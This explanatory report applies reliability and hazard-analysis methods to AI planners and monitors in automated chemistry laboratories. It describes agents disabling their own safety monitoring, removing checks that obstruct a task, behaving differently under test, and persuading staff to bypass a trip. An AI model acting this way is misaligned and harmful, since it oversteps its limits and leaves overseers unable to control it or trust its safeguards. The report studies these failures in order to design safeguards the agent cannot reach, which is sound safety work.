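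The response must also depend only on the current input. A planner that continues one conversation for weeks breaks this condition, because an early mistake can affect a later answer. Ladkin and Littlewood accept a temperature monitor that remembers recent readings, since an analyst can treat the whole sequence of readings as one input. They doubt that this works for an operating system, because the exact sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown will hardly ever occur again. A laboratory could make a monitoring model more like the temperature monitor by starting a new conversation for each decision and including only a fixed number of recent readings.

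Unknown dependencies can also invalidate the figure. The developer of one program told assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals, but the program soon malfunctioned when they switched on a GPS jammer. A hosted model might likewise depend on something the laboratory does not know about, such as how busy the supplier's computers are.

Ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims about reliability, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). One remedy is to calculate with the least favourable assumptions that an assessor cannot rule out. Salako and Muhammad (2025) take this approach in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, where they derive worst-case probabilities of future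 operation without failure.

A model with systematic errors can still have a PFD, but these errors are another reason to use one only when the model is fixed, its task is narrow and its inputs are stable. Even a model with a low PFD may contain many faults. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years.

A simple backup makes systematic errors easier to handle. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. Engineers cannot credibly claim that the main system is perfect, but they may be able to show that the backup's design probably is. Littlewood then calculates

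**probability that both fail = PFD of the main system × probability that the backup's design is imperfect**

If a monitoring model has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 and there is a 1 percent chance that a hard-wired cut-out has a design fault, the formula gives a combined PFD of 0.001. It pessimistically assumes that a flawed cut-out fails whenever the model does. It also assumes that the model's failures are independent of whether the cut-out's design is perfect, which Littlewood finds more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. The formula covers only design faults, so the analyst must add the chance that the cut-out's hardware breaks.

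### Safeguards within an agent's reach

Littlewood's argument also depends on the backup staying as the engineers built it, and LOPA makes the same assumption about every safeguard. LOPA allows for a safeguard wearing out or being left switched off, but not for the process itself interfering with it. A planner is part of the process and acts on its surroundings to complete a task. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

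An agent may remove a check even if it has no harmful goal. For example, a planner that has to finish a series of experiments by morning may treat removing a check as part of the job if the check keeps stopping it.

Even in ordinary plants, safeguards are less independent than they must be for multiplying their failure rates to be valid. Bridges and colleagues point out that these rates tend to drift in the same direction, because the same management systems control maintenance and human error. They report that American nuclear operators had to show that a meltdown would happen at most once per million reactor-years, but the world's reactors had five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, more than 500 times the predicted rate.

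Bridges and colleagues conclude that any calculated risk below 0.0001 per year is meaningless, and they advise analysts to trust comparisons between options more than the numbers themselves. By their standard, the laboratory in the catalyst example could not show that it had met its target of 0.00001 deaths per year, but it could still conclude that a slow pump is better than a second language model.

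An agent can make safeguard failures much more dependent on each other. Engineers measure a safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) when nobody is interfering with it, but the probabilities multiplied together should be those of failure when the safeguard has to block something the agent is trying to do. If the agent can reach several safeguards, one decision may defeat them all.

Suppose four software safeguards run on separate computers, each with a PFD of 0.1, and an agent has enough access to switch all of them off. The shares of demands in this table are assumptions.

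| Arrangement | Probability that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| The agent never interferes | 0.0001 |
| The agent switches off all four in 1 of 100 demands | 0.0101 |
| The same agent, with a fifth software safeguard | 0.0100 |
| A better agent, which interferes in 1 of 1,000 demands | 0.0011 |
| The original agent, with one safeguard replaced by a separate trip with a PFD of 0.01 | 0.00011 |

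The agent's occasional interference makes total failure about 100 times as likely, and adding a fifth safeguard that the agent can also reach hardly changes that probability. A model that interferes a tenth as often lowers it, but the separate trip lowers it ten times more. The agent's commands can't reach the trip, so the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the same whether or not the agent interferes with the other safeguards.

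The trip also needs no new tests when the laboratory updates the model. By contrast, showing that an agent interferes in fewer than 1 of 1,000 demands would take about 3,000 tests without any interference for each version. An agent may behave differently in a test than in a real experiment, and a more capable agent may be better at getting around obstacles.

Physical separation does not stop a planner from persuading a tired technician to bypass the trip, or from choosing a reaction whose solid deposits block a relief valve. The laboratory needs a rule for staff about bypassing the trip and a hazard analysis that covers the deposits.

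### Fault trees, STPA and safety cases

Three other methods cover some of these gaps, and the catalyst reaction can illustrate all three. In the basic LOPA, the planner orders the catalyst all at once ten times per year. A software check, a human approver, a temperature trip and a relief device reduce the result to 0.0001 deaths per year. The further details are invented.

A fault tree works back from the accident and can reveal a cause of failure that several safeguards share. Suppose the planner, the software check and the approver all take the minimum addition time from the same recipe file. Once in ten years, someone enters 3 minutes instead of 30, causing one fast addition before staff correct the file. The check and the approver both accept the plan, leaving only the trip and the relief device as safeguards.

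| Branch | Calculation | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| The planner makes the error | 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The recipe file is wrong | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 0.0002 |

The file error is 100 times rarer than the planner's error, but it doubles the risk because it gets past two safeguards. An analyst could enter it in a LOPA as a separate scenario, but only after someone had thought of it. Drawing the tree makes it more likely that someone will. The tree can also show an agent's interference as one event that defeats several safeguards, although the analyst still needs a probability for that event.

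Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes how they define the losses and hazards, draw the controllers with their commands and feedback, and work out what could make a command unsafe, considering four ways this can happen.

| Problem with the command | Example for "add the catalyst" |
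|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The planner records a dose that it never ordered, and a later step heats the unreacted material |
| The controller gives it in unsafe conditions | The pump starts while the cooling is off |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The catalyst goes in before the solvent |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The addition takes one minute instead of 30 |

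STPA can find accidents in which nothing breaks. Suppose the scheduling software stops the stirrer so that a robot arm can take a sample, while the pump continues a correct 30-minute addition. Restarting the stirrer is then as dangerous as it is after a stirrer failure, even though both programs have worked as intended. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) says that STPA recognises such interactions between correctly working parts, and that older methods were not designed for them.

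The interlock that stops the feed when mixing fails would also prevent this accident, if it also acts when software stops the stirrer on purpose. The drawing would also show any route the planner could use to send a command to the temperature trip. But STPA does not calculate frequencies, so it cannot show whether a SIL 1 trip is enough.

A **safety case** is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the slow pump, the main claim could be that no catalyst dose can start a runaway. That claim would rest on narrower ones, for example that the pump delivers at most 1.2 mL per minute, that the cooling removes at least 1,000 watts and that the catalyst has no other way into the vessel. A flow test, a heat measurement and an inspection would support these narrower claims. A reviewer could point out that nobody has ruled out a catalyst solution ten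 times too strong.

A safety case is also a good place to justify a PFD. Ladkin and Littlewood want any safety case that relies on test statistics to document why the statistical conditions hold. For a monitoring model, the laboratory would have to explain why the test faults resemble future ones and how it clears the model's memory between decisions. However, a persuasive safety case can still omit a scenario that the LOPA missed, and reviewers may not notice.

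The methods work best together. A laboratory can use STPA to find dangerous commands, LOPA to estimate the risk from the clear-cut scenarios, and a fault tree for scenarios where several safeguards could fail from the same cause. The safety case can then record the assumptions behind all three analyses.

### Published uses on agents and laboratories

STPA seems to have come closest to a language-model planner so far in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which adapted it to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent had tools to read events, change them and send emails. Even if all three tools worked correctly, it could reveal a private medical appointment to colleagues. The researchers turned this hazard into a rule on where private data may go.

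Doshi and colleagues then checked a formal model of the system by having software search every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks of private data without the rules but none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They want separate software to enforce such rules by intercepting each tool call, but they have not built it yet. They focus on agents with narrow tasks because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

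*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to language-model tools that help engineers with safety analysis. The controllers in its analysis include the model, the software that validates its output and an on-call engineer. The hazards include unlogged model calls and reports sent out with unresolved errors. A laboratory that uses a model to list its accident scenarios would face similar problems.

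Research on the other two methods is less directly related to laboratory planners. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can trace malfunctions through 126 fault trees, but does not use fault trees to analyse the models' own failures. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for safety cases. It addresses problems that conventional equipment rarely poses, such as abilities that developers discover only through testing and systems that keep changing after release.

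No one appears to have published a fault tree, STPA or safety case for a complete self-driving laboratory. *PREVENT* (2025) addresses part of the problem by assessing risks before and during mobile robot chemists' tasks. It uses behaviour trees, which select a robot's next action according to set conditions. The hazards include dropped vials, contaminated gloves and small spills, which a robot's usual distance and force sensors can miss.
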